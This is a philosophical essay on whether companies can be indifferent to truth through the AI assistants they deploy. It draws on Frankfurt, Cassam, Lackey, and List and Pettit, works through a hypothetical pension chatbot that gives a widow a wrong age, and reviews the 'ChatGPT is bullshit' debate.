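# Whether organizations can be indifferent to truth through the systems they deploy

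## What does it mean to be indifferent to truth?

People are indifferent to truth when they say something, or cause it to be said, regardless of whether it is true. The Princeton philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known analysis of this fault in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, and called the speech that results from it bullshit. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* notes that many philosophers now apply the word to the output of AI chatbots. It is less settled whether the word can also apply to a company, particularly one that releases a system built to produce plausible text.

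Suppose a software firm sells an assistant that answers questions about pensions. Before the launch, its staff test the assistant with a thousand questions and find that forty of the answers are false. The false answers have the same even, confident tone as the true ones. The managers see the figure and launch on the planned date. Some weeks later, a widow asks at what age she can draw on her late husband's pension, and the assistant answers 55 when the correct age is 60.

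A critic who complains that the firm does not care might mean that it has no interest in whether the answers are true, that it has no interest in what happens to the widow, or only that it should have tested for longer. None of these follows from the figure of forty in a thousand. The publisher of a printed encyclopedia also knows that some entries are wrong and prints it anyway, and nobody concludes that the editors are indifferent to truth. If the critic is right, the firm lacks something that the editors have, though it is hard to say what.

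### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. A liar must think he knows the truth, and to lie well he must design his falsehood around it, so he watches the facts as closely as an honest person does. The bullshitter does not watch them. He chooses what to say for some other purpose, and whether a sentence is true gives him no reason to say it or hold it back. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who declaims about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot and is not trying to give them beliefs about American history.

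On Frankfurt's account, bullshit need not be false. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may match the original in every detail but is still faulty because of how it was made. So an assistant that gets 96 percent of its answers right could still be the product of indifference to truth, and a much less accurate one could be the work of people who tried hard to make it accurate. Careful work does not rule out indifference either. Frankfurt takes some of his clearest cases from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to choose every word carefully for its effect.

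Frankfurt discusses an anecdote that shows how indifference to truth differs from a mistake. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein, disgusted, replied that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite like that, but he takes the complaint seriously. As Wittgenstein hears her, Pascal is not even trying to describe her feeling correctly, whereas someone who makes a careless mistake is trying to get things right but lapses.

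Andreas Stokke, a philosopher at Uppsala University, finds four conditions in Frankfurt's account:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Critics have offered counterexamples to all four conditions. Frankfurt gave up the fourth. He came to think that advertisers decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and that they are also lying when they know a claim is false. The third fits Pascal badly, since she was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) notes that some writers therefore distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which lacks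 that intention. The second condition fits sellers badly, because they usually want customers to believe the pitch.

Stokke and Fallis (2025) propose a test for the first condition in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*. On this test, truth fails to guide a speaker when she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it true or false. In one of their examples, Jerry, who would rather watch television, turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is having dinner with his mother. In another, Louise tells a customer on his way to Chicago that it always rains there at this time of year, because she wants to sell him an umbrella. Both are lying, because they believe that what they say is false, but Stokke and Fallis suggest that only Louise is also bullshitting. She would have said the same thing to sell the umbrella even if she had believed it, whereas Jerry, if he really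 had plans with his mother, would have mentioned them because he had them.

Stokke and Fallis propose this test tentatively, and they themselves raise the worry that Louise would simply be reporting the weather if she believed what she said. Still, the test improves on the rough definition given at the start, which counts Jerry as well as Louise as indifferent to truth because he would have said the same words either way. The test excludes Jerry because his reason for saying them would depend on whether they were true.

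The test needs adapting before it fits the pension firm. Its managers have no belief about most of the assistant's answers, which do not exist until a customer asks, but they do have a belief about how reliable the answers are in general. The test should therefore be applied to the decision to release the assistant. If the managers would not have launched it on the same date and for the same reasons had they believed that half of its answers were false, truth made some difference to them. Applied this way, the test makes indifference a matter of degree, which it hardly is for a single sentence. A firm might delay or cancel a release over an error rate of 50 percent but not care whether the rate was four percent or one percent.

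### An attitude, or only the lack of one?

Frankfurt mostly describes indifference to truth as a lack of concern with it. Some philosophers hold that this lack is enough to make something a bullshitter, which makes the word easier to apply to machines because it requires no theory of what goes on inside them. But a stone also lacks any concern with truth, and nobody thinks that stones are bullshitters.

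One reply is that stones do not say anything. Even pebbles that the tide has pushed into the shape of the word "hi" are not greeting anyone. Frankfurt's remarks on Pascal suggest a better reply. Wittgenstein, he says, takes her to be engaged in an activity in which the distinction between true and false is crucial. A lack of concern is a fault only in someone who is doing something that calls for concern. A pension adviser, unlike a stone, is describing something, and if he has no interest in whether his description is correct, that seems to be enough to make him indifferent to truth, whether or not he also has some further attitude of not caring.

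Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, reads Frankfurt as treating indifference as an attitude that a person takes, and objects that this makes the account too narrow. He borrows from Stokke the example of Lisa, who is excited about a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about and exclaims that the fishing there is outstanding. Lisa cares very much whether this is true, but she has no evidence for it. Briciu would define bullshit as carelessness towards the evidence for what one says. A critic would then only need to show that a firm had poor grounds for the answers it was selling. But the definition also covers sincere people whom others have misled, such as a parent who has read on the internet that vaccines cause autism, and it is odd to accuse that parent of not caring what is true. Carelessness about evidence is often a sign of indifference to truth, but it probably should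 not define it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) defines bullshit without reference to anyone's attitude. It counts a system as bullshitting if its reward function, the formula that scores its outputs during training, takes no account of truth, and it holds that there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. This is comparatively easy to establish about a machine, but it does not by itself accuse anyone, since it requires no bullshitter. In *On bullshit and lies*, Zubia Landa (2025) observes that philosophers have reached no consensus on what indifference to truth is. She proposes that liars have to assume responsibility for what they say, while bullshitters remain indifferent to that responsibility.

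*Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) gives the fullest description of the attitude itself. The philosopher Quassim Cassam uses the term for not caring much whether one's beliefs fit the facts or whether the best evidence supports them. He had in mind certain politicians who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union in 2016. Some insouciant people feel contempt for evidence, while others cannot be bothered to look for it. The main product of the attitude is bullshit. Cassam counts insouciance as a vice because it systematically gets in the way of knowledge and reflects badly on whoever has it.

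He also insists that indifference is more than an absence of concern, because not caring feels like something. This is plausible for people, but it is hard to see what a company would feel. Either the fault doesn't require the feeling, or only the people inside the company can have the fault. The problem is smaller, but remains, if indifference is defined as a lack of concern in someone whose activity calls for it.

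### Lying, negligence, recklessness and wilful blindness

Suppose a human adviser, rather than a machine, had told the widow she could draw the pension at 55. What he did wrong would depend on his state of mind.

To lie is to assert what one believes to be false. He is lying if he believes the age is 60 but says 55, perhaps to earn a fee on an early withdrawal.

He is negligent if he reads the figure from last year's table without noticing that the rules have changed. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a negligent person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not. A reckless person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it, departing grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. So the adviser is reckless if he has heard that the rules changed for many widows, knows that his table may be out of date, and gives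 her the figure anyway because checking would take ten minutes. These definitions are for criminal law, but the same contrast applies in ordinary speech.

The pension firm knowingly took a risk, so whether it was reckless depends largely on whether that risk was "unjustifiable." The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter as saying that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless if he serves a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. A firm might similarly argue that a mostly reliable assistant helps many people who could never afford an adviser. The strength of that argument depends on how bad the errors are and what it would have cost to prevent them.

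Wilful blindness is avoiding knowledge that one suspects is available. The adviser is wilfully blind if he strongly suspects that the age has gone up and throws away the regulator's circular unopened so that he can say he never knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case summarized on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness alone does not meet this standard, as the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains. The Court found that the conduct of a company, Pentalpha, did meet it.

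The adviser is indifferent to truth if he says 55 because clients like a low number, and would have said it for that reason whatever he believed. He may also be reckless, if he knows what is at stake for her. But a reckless adviser need not be indifferent, since he may sincerely hope that his old table is right. The wilfully blind adviser is, strictly speaking, not indifferent, because he goes to some trouble to avoid the truth, knowing that it would affect what he could say next. If the pension firm had cancelled a test for fear of the result, that would be evidence against indifference and for something arguably worse.

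### Indifference to truth and indifference to harm

A critic who complains that the firm does not care may mean that it does not care about the widow. That is different from being indifferent to truth, and Cassam's discussion of the tobacco industry shows that an industry can care about the evidence without caring about the people it harms. From the 1950s the industry paid for research meant to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. It cared a great deal about what the evidence showed, and many of its executives gave up smoking when they saw it. Cassam concludes that the scientists it employed lied about the dangers rather than bullshitting about them. Their fault was that they were hostile to other people's knowledge and willing to let smokers die.

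The law also has a notion of indifference to harm. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* defines reckless conduct that manifests "extreme indifference" to protected interests as an extreme deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. This standard compares the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's, regardless of what the defendant feels.

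A firm could be careful about harm but indifferent to truth, at least on some subjects. It might block every answer about drug doses for fear of hurting someone, but never check whether the quotations its assistant attributes to famous people are real.

A firm that checks its answers only because false ones lead to lawsuits is a harder case. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter may look at the facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he says, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the right sort of concern for truth. But by that standard, a pharmacist who labels bottles correctly only because he fears being sued would also be indifferent to truth. Stokke and Fallis point out that people rarely say what is true only because it is true. If the truth makes a difference to what the pharmacist writes on the bottle, he is not indifferent to it, even if his motive is not admirable,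 and the same should be true of a company.

### What a language model is and why it produces falsehoods

Today, an assistant like the pension firm's would almost certainly run on a language model. This is a program that uses adjustable values, often billions of them, to calculate how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers set these values by running the program over vast amounts of writing and repeatedly adjusting them to make the token that actually came next more probable. They then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing it. To produce an answer, the model calculates the probabilities, picks one of the likelier tokens (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

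Much of what the program writes is true, because people write down many true things and training reproduces the patterns in their writing. After "the capital of France is", the most likely next word is "Paris". Errors arise where the writing on a subject is sparse, out of date or contradictory. The program can still calculate a likely next token, but 55 is as plausible a pension age as 60. The basic procedure does not check the sentence against the facts before the customer sees it. A false statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. To reduce these errors, developers have made many assistants look up documents, use a calculator or work through a problem at length before answering. Some errors remain, and how far the training itself encourages confident guessing is a separate question.

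### What a charge against a company has to establish

Frankfurt thought that bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about more than they know. A firm that sells an answer to every question creates such circumstances, but a program produces the sentences, and it is far from clear that a program can care or fail to care about anything. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), suggested seeing such systems as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which implies that they act for somebody. One reader had already objected in the comments that companies that misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters, though on Frankfurt's later view they could be both.

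Someone can repeat bullshit without being indifferent to truth. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose criticism of Frankfurt Briciu discusses, imagined an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it in good faith; if there is any indifference in that case, it lies with whoever wrote the text. Something similar might be true of the pension firm and its assistant. To establish that the firm is indifferent, the critic would have to show that a company can have attitudes of its own, beyond those of its staff, and that the assistant's answers express them in a way that a faulty toaster does not express its manufacturer's attitudes. The critic would also need evidence, from how the firm trained the assistant, what it knew at the launch and what it told its customers, that its attitude was indifference and not a considered decision to tolerate some errors. Whether the firm would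 be to blame is a further question. Cassam holds people responsible for their insouciance while admitting that they seldom choose what they care about. A company can at least rewrite its procedures, so it may have less of an excuse.

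## Can a company have beliefs and attitudes of its own?

Suppose everyone at the pension firm wants the assistant's answers to be true. Whether the firm itself could still be indifferent to truth depends on what it takes for a company, as distinct from its staff, to have an attitude. Philosophers have studied this question mainly for belief, because people often say that a company believed its product was safe, or knew that it was not.

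### Adding up the members' beliefs

On the simplest account, which philosophers call summative, a group believes something when its members do. Some versions require all members to believe it, others only most or some. Ball illustrates the idea in *Critical Notice*, a discussion of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's book on groups, with the sentence "They lifted a piano," which can mean that each person lifted one alone or that they lifted one together. A summative theorist reads "the firm believes the assistant is accurate" in the first way, as a statement about what people in the firm each believe.

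This suits a trainload of passengers better than a company, where some people's opinions count for more than others'. Ball imagines two worlds with the same organization, whose members hold the same beliefs in both. In one world, the chief executive believes the claim in question and a junior employee rejects it; in the other, the two have swapped jobs. The organization might well believe the claim only in the world where the person who believes it is in charge. Many writers therefore consider only "operative members", the people whose position gives them a say in the group's decisions. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer, 2022) gives the example of staff at a local Apple store, who belong to Apple but do not decide what it believes.

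Even with this restriction, the account leaves out views that an organization seems to hold only in writing. Ball describes an organization with a written policy for a rare kind of event. The policy's author has left, and no current member has read it or has any opinion on the matter. When the event happens, the staff will look up the policy and follow it. Ball suggests that the organization has a belief about what to do even before they look, because it is already in a state ready to cause action as beliefs do. On this view, looking up the policy is like a person recalling something.

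### Agreeing to hold a view

In Margaret Gilbert's account, group belief depends on what members do together. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew sets out its conditions in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021). A group believes a proposition if and only if it is common knowledge in the group that each member has intentionally and openly expressed willingness to accept it jointly with the others. Common knowledge means that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Gilbert herself speaks of a joint commitment. People can accept a proposition without believing it, since they can agree to treat it as true for their work while privately doubting it.

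Lackey rejects the account, but in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press) describes the sort of case that makes it attractive. The members of a philosophy department have one graduate place left and agree, after hours of discussion, that Jane Smith is the best-qualified applicant. None of them believes this, and each thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. Still, the department says she is the best, defends this to the administrators and works hard to recruit her. The natural explanation of its behaviour is that the department thinks she is the best.

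### Decision structures and the discursive dilemma

Peter French, in his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions and levels of authority, and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision by the people in those positions is the company's own. It is the company's own if they followed the right procedure and the decision fits company policy. Their private motives do not matter. If the pension firm's head of product approves the launch to get a bonus, and its head of legal approves it to get home early, the firm may still have launched the assistant for a reason neither of them had, such as a policy of entering any market with enough customers.

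The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask more generally what makes something an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

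These conditions don't require a brain, so a group can meet them if it has some way of forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation. List's *Collective Wisdom* contrasts groups of this kind with a random crowd of pedestrians, which is not integrated enough to be an agent.

List and Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that a voting procedure can do more than summarize what the voters think. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla decide for the pension firm whether to release the assistant. They agree that they should release it if, and only if, errors are rare enough and users will check the answers. They vote as follows.

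| | Errors are rare enough | Users will check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the committee votes directly on release, it will reject the assistant, even though its minutes will show that it accepted both conditions it had called sufficient for release. If it instead votes on the two conditions and draws its conclusion from the results, its record will be consistent, but it will release an assistant that two of its three members think it should hold back.

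Other committees can have the same problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, recall their earlier proof that no procedure for combining judgments can guarantee consistent results while meeting certain minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. Majority voting does give consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all at one end and those who answer no are all at the other. Ana, Ben and Carla can't be lined up this way.

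A company that has to answer for its decisions over many years cannot keep contradicting itself, so it needs a procedure that sometimes overrides what most members think on a particular question. One option is to decide each premise by majority vote and then deduce the conclusion from the results. According to the theory of group belief that Pettigrew attributes to Pettit, the firm then believes that it should release the assistant. This belief still depends on what Ana, Ben and Carla think, but nobody could discover it by polling them about the release.

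### Lackey's argument from lies and bullshit

On all these accounts except the summative one, a group can believe something that most or all of its members do not. Lackey's *Group Belief: Lessons from Lies and Bullshit* challenges this. Its main example is a slightly fictionalized version of the tobacco company Philip Morris, whose directors all know the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's position is that smoking is neither very addictive nor harmful, and the company prints this in its advertisements.

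The company seems plainly to be lying, but Gilbert's account implies that it isn't. To lie, it must say something it believes to be false, and on her account the directors' agreement has given it the belief that smoking is harmless. Any company could escape a charge of lying in the same way, by having its directors make such an agreement before it speaks.

Lackey makes the same argument about bullshit. In her example, executives at the oil company BP jointly spread assurances about the chemicals used to clean up the Deepwater Horizon spill, without caring whether the assurances were true. On Gilbert's account, BP believed them. This example is less damaging to Gilbert's account than the tobacco case, because a bullshitter, unlike a liar, may believe what he says. A company that adopts a belief because it is good for business, and repeats it for the same reason, could still be bullshitting.

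Lackey's own account ties the group's beliefs more closely to people's. A group believes a proposition if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it; and
2. their grounds for believing it, when added together, are not substantively incoherent.

The tobacco company's directors believe, on the same scientific evidence, that smoking is dangerous, so the company believes it too and is lying. The directors cannot change this by passing a resolution.

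An example about justified belief that Lackey gives in The Philosophers' Magazine helps explain the second condition. Ninety-nine prison guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them have good reason to think that it is Alan alone, another third Bart alone, and the rest Chris alone. All 99 justifiably believe that somebody is planning an escape, but for each prisoner, 66 guards justifiably believe that he is not. If the majority's justified beliefs were the group's, the group would justifiably believe both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is. Lackey avoids this contradiction by holding that a group has no justified belief when its members' grounds conflict so badly.

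She also uses a version of the discursive dilemma against the premise-based theory. Three tobacco directors know that smoking is safe only if it doesn't cause lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease. Each believes it causes a different one of these diseases and not the other two. So all three believe smoking is unsafe, but for each disease a majority believes smoking doesn't cause it. On the premise-based theory, the company believes smoking is safe and would not be lying if it said so.

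Pettigrew suspects that the real history of the tobacco industry influences our reaction, so he replaces the directors with the scientific committee of a public health body. Its members rule out a risk only if they are more than 95 percent sure that it is absent. Misled by bad evidence, each member is 99 percent sure that smoking does not cause two of the diseases and 93 percent sure about the third, which differs from member to member. None of them can be more than 93 percent sure that smoking is safe, so none believes it. But their average confidence is 97 percent for each disease, and the committee's confidence that smoking is safe could be above 95 percent if the risks tend to go together. If the risks are independent, it is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91 percent. The yes-or-no votes are the same in both cases, so they don't determine what the committee believes. Pettigrew concludes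 that the premise-based theory sometimes goes wrong, but not always in the cases Lackey identifies. Ana, Ben and Carla discard the same information when they vote yes or no on whether errors are "rare enough".

### Replies to Lackey

Schwengerer accepts that companies can lie, but denies that Philip Morris does so in Lackey's example. If the company itself has the scientific evidence, it has failed to adjust its belief to it. If only the directors have the evidence, because they have refused to accept it on the company's behalf, then the company lacks evidence it ought to have. In both cases, he argues, the company is to blame for an intentional epistemic mistake, not a lie. "Mistake" seems a mild word for a plan to mislead smokers. A company that forms its beliefs to suit its finances, whatever the evidence, comes close to what Cassam calls epistemic insouciance. So even if Schwengerer is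 right and such a company is not lying, it may still be indifferent to truth.

Lackey's own account may also let companies avoid counting as insincere. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, points out that Philip Morris could pack its board with people who sincerely believe that smoking is harmless. With enough of them, the company would believe it too, and its advertisements would be sincere. It would still be just as responsible, which leads Nagel to doubt that intuitions about responsibility are the best guide to what belief is. An AI developer could end up in a similar position unintentionally, by promoting enthusiasts.

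Nagel also questions the requirement that members' grounds cohere. She imagines an anti-vaccination group that believes a vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half its members think the manufacturer faked its data about a dangerous disease, and the other half think the disease is not dangerous. The shared conclusion still explains what the group does and whom it expels. Nagel suggests that the group might have an irrational belief rather than no belief at all. The same could be said of managers who all think an assistant is safe to release, if half of them believe that errors are rare but users never check, and the other half believe that errors are common but users always check.

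Another difficulty is that a company may know things that none of its human members know. Nagel thinks that Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference, because she found the restaurant with its browser and got there with its maps. Probably no employee has any belief about her dinner, yet Google's services treat her differently because of it. She considers counting the algorithms as operative members of the company, but is unsure whether ordinary ways of judging minds apply to such a company.

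Pettigrew thinks that "group belief" covers several things, just as "probability" can mean either the chance of an event or someone's confidence that it will happen. He therefore stops looking for a single correct account. This seems sensible for companies. To predict what Philip Morris will print, it helps to know what the board has agreed to say, but to know whether the company is lying, we need to find out what the directors believe.

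### Indifference in a company whose staff care

None of these accounts directly covers indifference to truth, because it is not a belief. The summative account is the easiest to extend. On this view, the pension firm is indifferent if enough of its members are, and it is not indifferent because they all care about the truth. Lackey's account gives the same result if her first condition applies to concern as well as to belief.

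This can be hard to reconcile with how the firm behaves. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) discusses pluralistic ignorance, in which people in a group each think they hold a minority view when most of the group shares it. Hyska argues that, on Lackey's account, a company in this condition can be wrong about its own beliefs. Something similar could happen with concern. Suppose every manager at the pension firm worries about false answers but thinks the others would find the worry tiresome, so nobody mentions it and they approve the launch. On an account based only on the members' attitudes, the firm cares about truth, although this concern has no effect on anything it does.

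On Gilbert's account, a firm would have an attitude of not caring only if its members made something like an open agreement not to care, which few managers would do. But if indifference is only a lack of concern in someone whose activity calls for it, the firm is indifferent unless its members have jointly committed themselves to accuracy, even if they worry about it privately. The firm could also stop counting as indifferent too easily, by adopting a statement that accuracy matters and then carrying on as before. Lackey objects to the idea that a company can adopt beliefs at will, and the same objection applies to values.

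For French, and for List and Pettit, a firm's attitudes depend on what its way of deciding takes into account. Suppose the only questions on the release form are whether the assistant will be ready on time and whether it will sell. Ana, Ben and Carla care about errors, but each assumes that another department is handling them. They answer yes to both questions, and the firm launches. Nothing in the decision represents the error rate, and none of the firm's goals makes it relevant. On these accounts, the firm can be indifferent to truth even though every employee cares about it.

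A firm would have to be rather unusual, though, to be thoroughly indifferent to truth while its employees cared about it. If Ana would have refused to sign on learning that half the answers were false, then truth would have made a difference to the release, and her concern would be part of how the firm decides. Something would have to keep the employees' concern from affecting the decision. Perhaps the error figures go to a team with no say over launches, or the form has no space for an objection. The discursive dilemma alone does not do this. When the original committee released the assistant against the wishes of Ben and Carla, it had at least voted on whether errors were rare enough.

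Truth could also affect what a firm releases even if nobody there cared about it except as a source of income. For example, the firm could pay testers a bonus for every false answer they find and refuse to release anything with more than a set number of errors.

The accounts that look at how a company makes decisions seem to fit indifference best, because the fault is that truth makes no difference to what one does. Lackey's focus on the operative members is more useful for lying, which usually requires someone to know that the statement is false.

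### The case against company minds

Kirk Ludwig argues in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) that talk of a company's beliefs and attitudes is a roundabout way of talking about people. Corporations seem to have minds because their goals and beliefs outlast the people who work for them. Ludwig explains this appearance through what he calls status roles. A chief executive's signature can bind a firm because people accept that it can, just as a banknote can buy things because people accept that it can. Unlike a banknote, a chief executive performs her function partly by acting intentionally in her role. On this approach, "the firm decided to launch" means that people in certain roles decided, in a way that others recognize. The roles remain when those people leave, so a single mind seems to have been at work throughout.

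The sceptic can answer the discursive dilemma in a similar way. The release committee has three members with opinions, a rule for combining their votes, and colleagues who will act on the result. Those facts fully explain the launch, and attributing a further belief to the firm would add nothing. A knockout tournament also combines many results by a rule, and its champion may be someone most of the players consider second-rate, but nobody thinks the tournament believes that the champion is the best.

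The argument also has a moral side, since attributing thoughts to a company can protect the people who had them. Hyska recounts how National Semiconductor, after failing to test chips that it sold to the US Defense Department, took complete responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame. Volkswagen did the opposite over its emissions fraud and blamed "a couple of software engineers". Lackey holds that responsibility must extend to both the group and its members, but a sceptic may think that we should first stop treating the company as a further party to blame.

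The main reply is List's indispensability argument. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because we need them to do physics. Economists explain firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game, often without asking who held which office. If a firm would have raised its prices whoever was in charge, an explanation that mentions only the person who raised them leaves something out. The sceptic can accept that such explanations are useful but deny that they are literally true, just as astronomers can say that the sun rises without meaning it literally. But the sceptic must still explain why treating firms as agents predicts so much, which Ludwig tries to do with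 his account of roles.

The sceptic can easily explain Lackey's tobacco company by saying that the directors lied, since they all knew the truth. The pension firm with the two-question form is harder to explain. Its staff all care about the truth, so the sceptic must say that nobody was indifferent to it and that the form was badly designed. A defender of group agents can accept every fact about the form and add that the firm was indifferent. Both would recommend the same repair. But if the person who designed the form left years ago, only the defender can accuse someone who is still there, the firm itself.

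## When a chatbot says something false, who is speaking?

When the pension assistant tells the widow that she can draw the pension at 55, the speaker might be the program, the firm that put it on its website, or the developer that trained the model behind it. Possibly nobody has said anything. Philosophers have mostly discussed the program. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a chatbot's falsehoods are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations, because lying and hallucinating both require some concern with how the world is, and a chatbot has none.

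### Is the program a bullshitter?

Hicks and his colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, the kind produced without trying to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue for this by considering two cases.

ChatGPT is indifferent to truth even when it is right, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to them, and its makers designed it to continue a text in a likely way, so that the result would pass for human writing. It therefore aims to be convincing, not accurate. True sentences are often likely ones, so it will be right more often than chance, but so will many human bullshitters, because some truth makes bullshit convincing.

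By itself, the first argument would also apply to a rock. Hicks and his colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and appears to perform speech acts of its own. That may not be enough, because a program without intentions only appears to be describing something, whereas a human pension adviser really is.

The second case depends on a claim about what the program's designers intended. A clock's mechanism only turns the hands at a steady rate, yet clockmakers design clocks to tell the time. Engineers who wanted accurate answers might likewise have chosen next-word prediction because it was the best method they had. We would need to know what the engineers wanted, tested for and corrected to tell whether they designed the program to be convincing rather than accurate. So a critic who argues from how the machine works is assuming part of what they are trying to prove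 about the company.

The argument for hard bullshit is more tentative, since it requires ChatGPT to have something like intentions. Hicks and his colleagues suggest two ways it might. Its developers shaped it through a process much like selective breeding, and some philosophers think that a history of selection can give a thing aims. Or we could take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and treat ChatGPT as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what it will do. We would predict it better by supposing that it wants to pass for a normal partner in conversation than by supposing that it wants to tell the truth. If either is enough for an intention, ChatGPT intends to seem like something with its own beliefs and purposes, and it misleads people about the nature of the exchange.

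The authors admit that this depends on controversial views about minds. It also depends on what the audience thinks. The widow probably knows she is typing to a program, so it doesn't deceive her about that, but she may wrongly assume it has looked up the rules.

### The people behind the program

Some passages in *ChatGPT is bullshit* place the fault with ChatGPT's creators and users. Whether or not ChatGPT is an agent, the paper observes, these people are agents who produce bullshit with it. The main example is a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true and wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. In this case, the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". The paper compares it with a thesaurus that a student has used to sound learned. The essay might well be bullshit, but nobody would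 call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. In the paper's view, ChatGPT falls between a pen and a human bullshitter, because it composes text without anyone directing each word. The paper also holds that, even if the program has no intentions, there is an attempt to deceive the reader "somewhere along the line".

The paper does not say where along the line the bullshit arises. The student's case cannot settle this for the pension firm, because the widow used the assistant to find out the truth and it misled her. If there is a human bullshitter in her case, it must be someone at the firm or the developer, and the paper does not argue separately that anyone there is indifferent to the truth.

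In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and his co-authors warn that attributing agency to programs may shift blame away from users and programmers. This is a good reason to avoid the word "hallucination", but calling the program a bullshitter could also shift blame onto it. "Bullshit machine" is safer because people expect a machine to have a maker.

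The paper also reports that, in early systems, connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics, improved its answers to simple mathematical questions only moderately, and that chatbots connected to search engines were still fairly likely to give fake information. It also expresses doubt that training in step-by-step reasoning would completely solve the problem. That doubt was correct, since current assistants still make things up. But developers now give many of them search tools, calculators and time to reason, and train them partly on tasks that reward only correct answers, so at least part of their design now aims at accuracy. To use the second half of the argument by cases today, someone would have to show that the makers of a particular product were not trying to make it accurate.

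### Motives and compasses

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks accounts like this one reach their verdict too quickly, because a chatbot's output may resemble bullshit but the chatbot lacks the aims Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, makes a similar point by asking what is wrong with bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive, and this is what threatens institutions that depend on respect for truth. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting. Routledge holds that chatbots, like the actor, have no motive that threatens truth.

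If this is right, it clears the chatbot, but a company that sells one usually has a further motive, such as winning subscribers or employing fewer people to answer the telephone. The company is therefore more like Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, who wanted the crowd to think him a patriot, than the chatbot is. Such a motive is not wrong in itself, since a bookshop has one too. The critic would still need to show that the company pursued it without regard to whether the chatbot's answers were true.

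Routledge also denies that a chatbot is indifferent to truth, arguing that it can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word is often the one that makes a sentence true. Routledge adds that how well this works depends on the training data and on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its job.

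The compass comparison also applies to developers. Magnetic north differs from geographic north, in some places by many degrees, and sailors correct for the difference using figures on their charts. People could criticize a compass maker who knew that some customers had no such charts and did not care where they ended up, but nobody would criticize the needle. Similarly, a developer knows, at least roughly, the subjects on which a likely sentence tends to be false.

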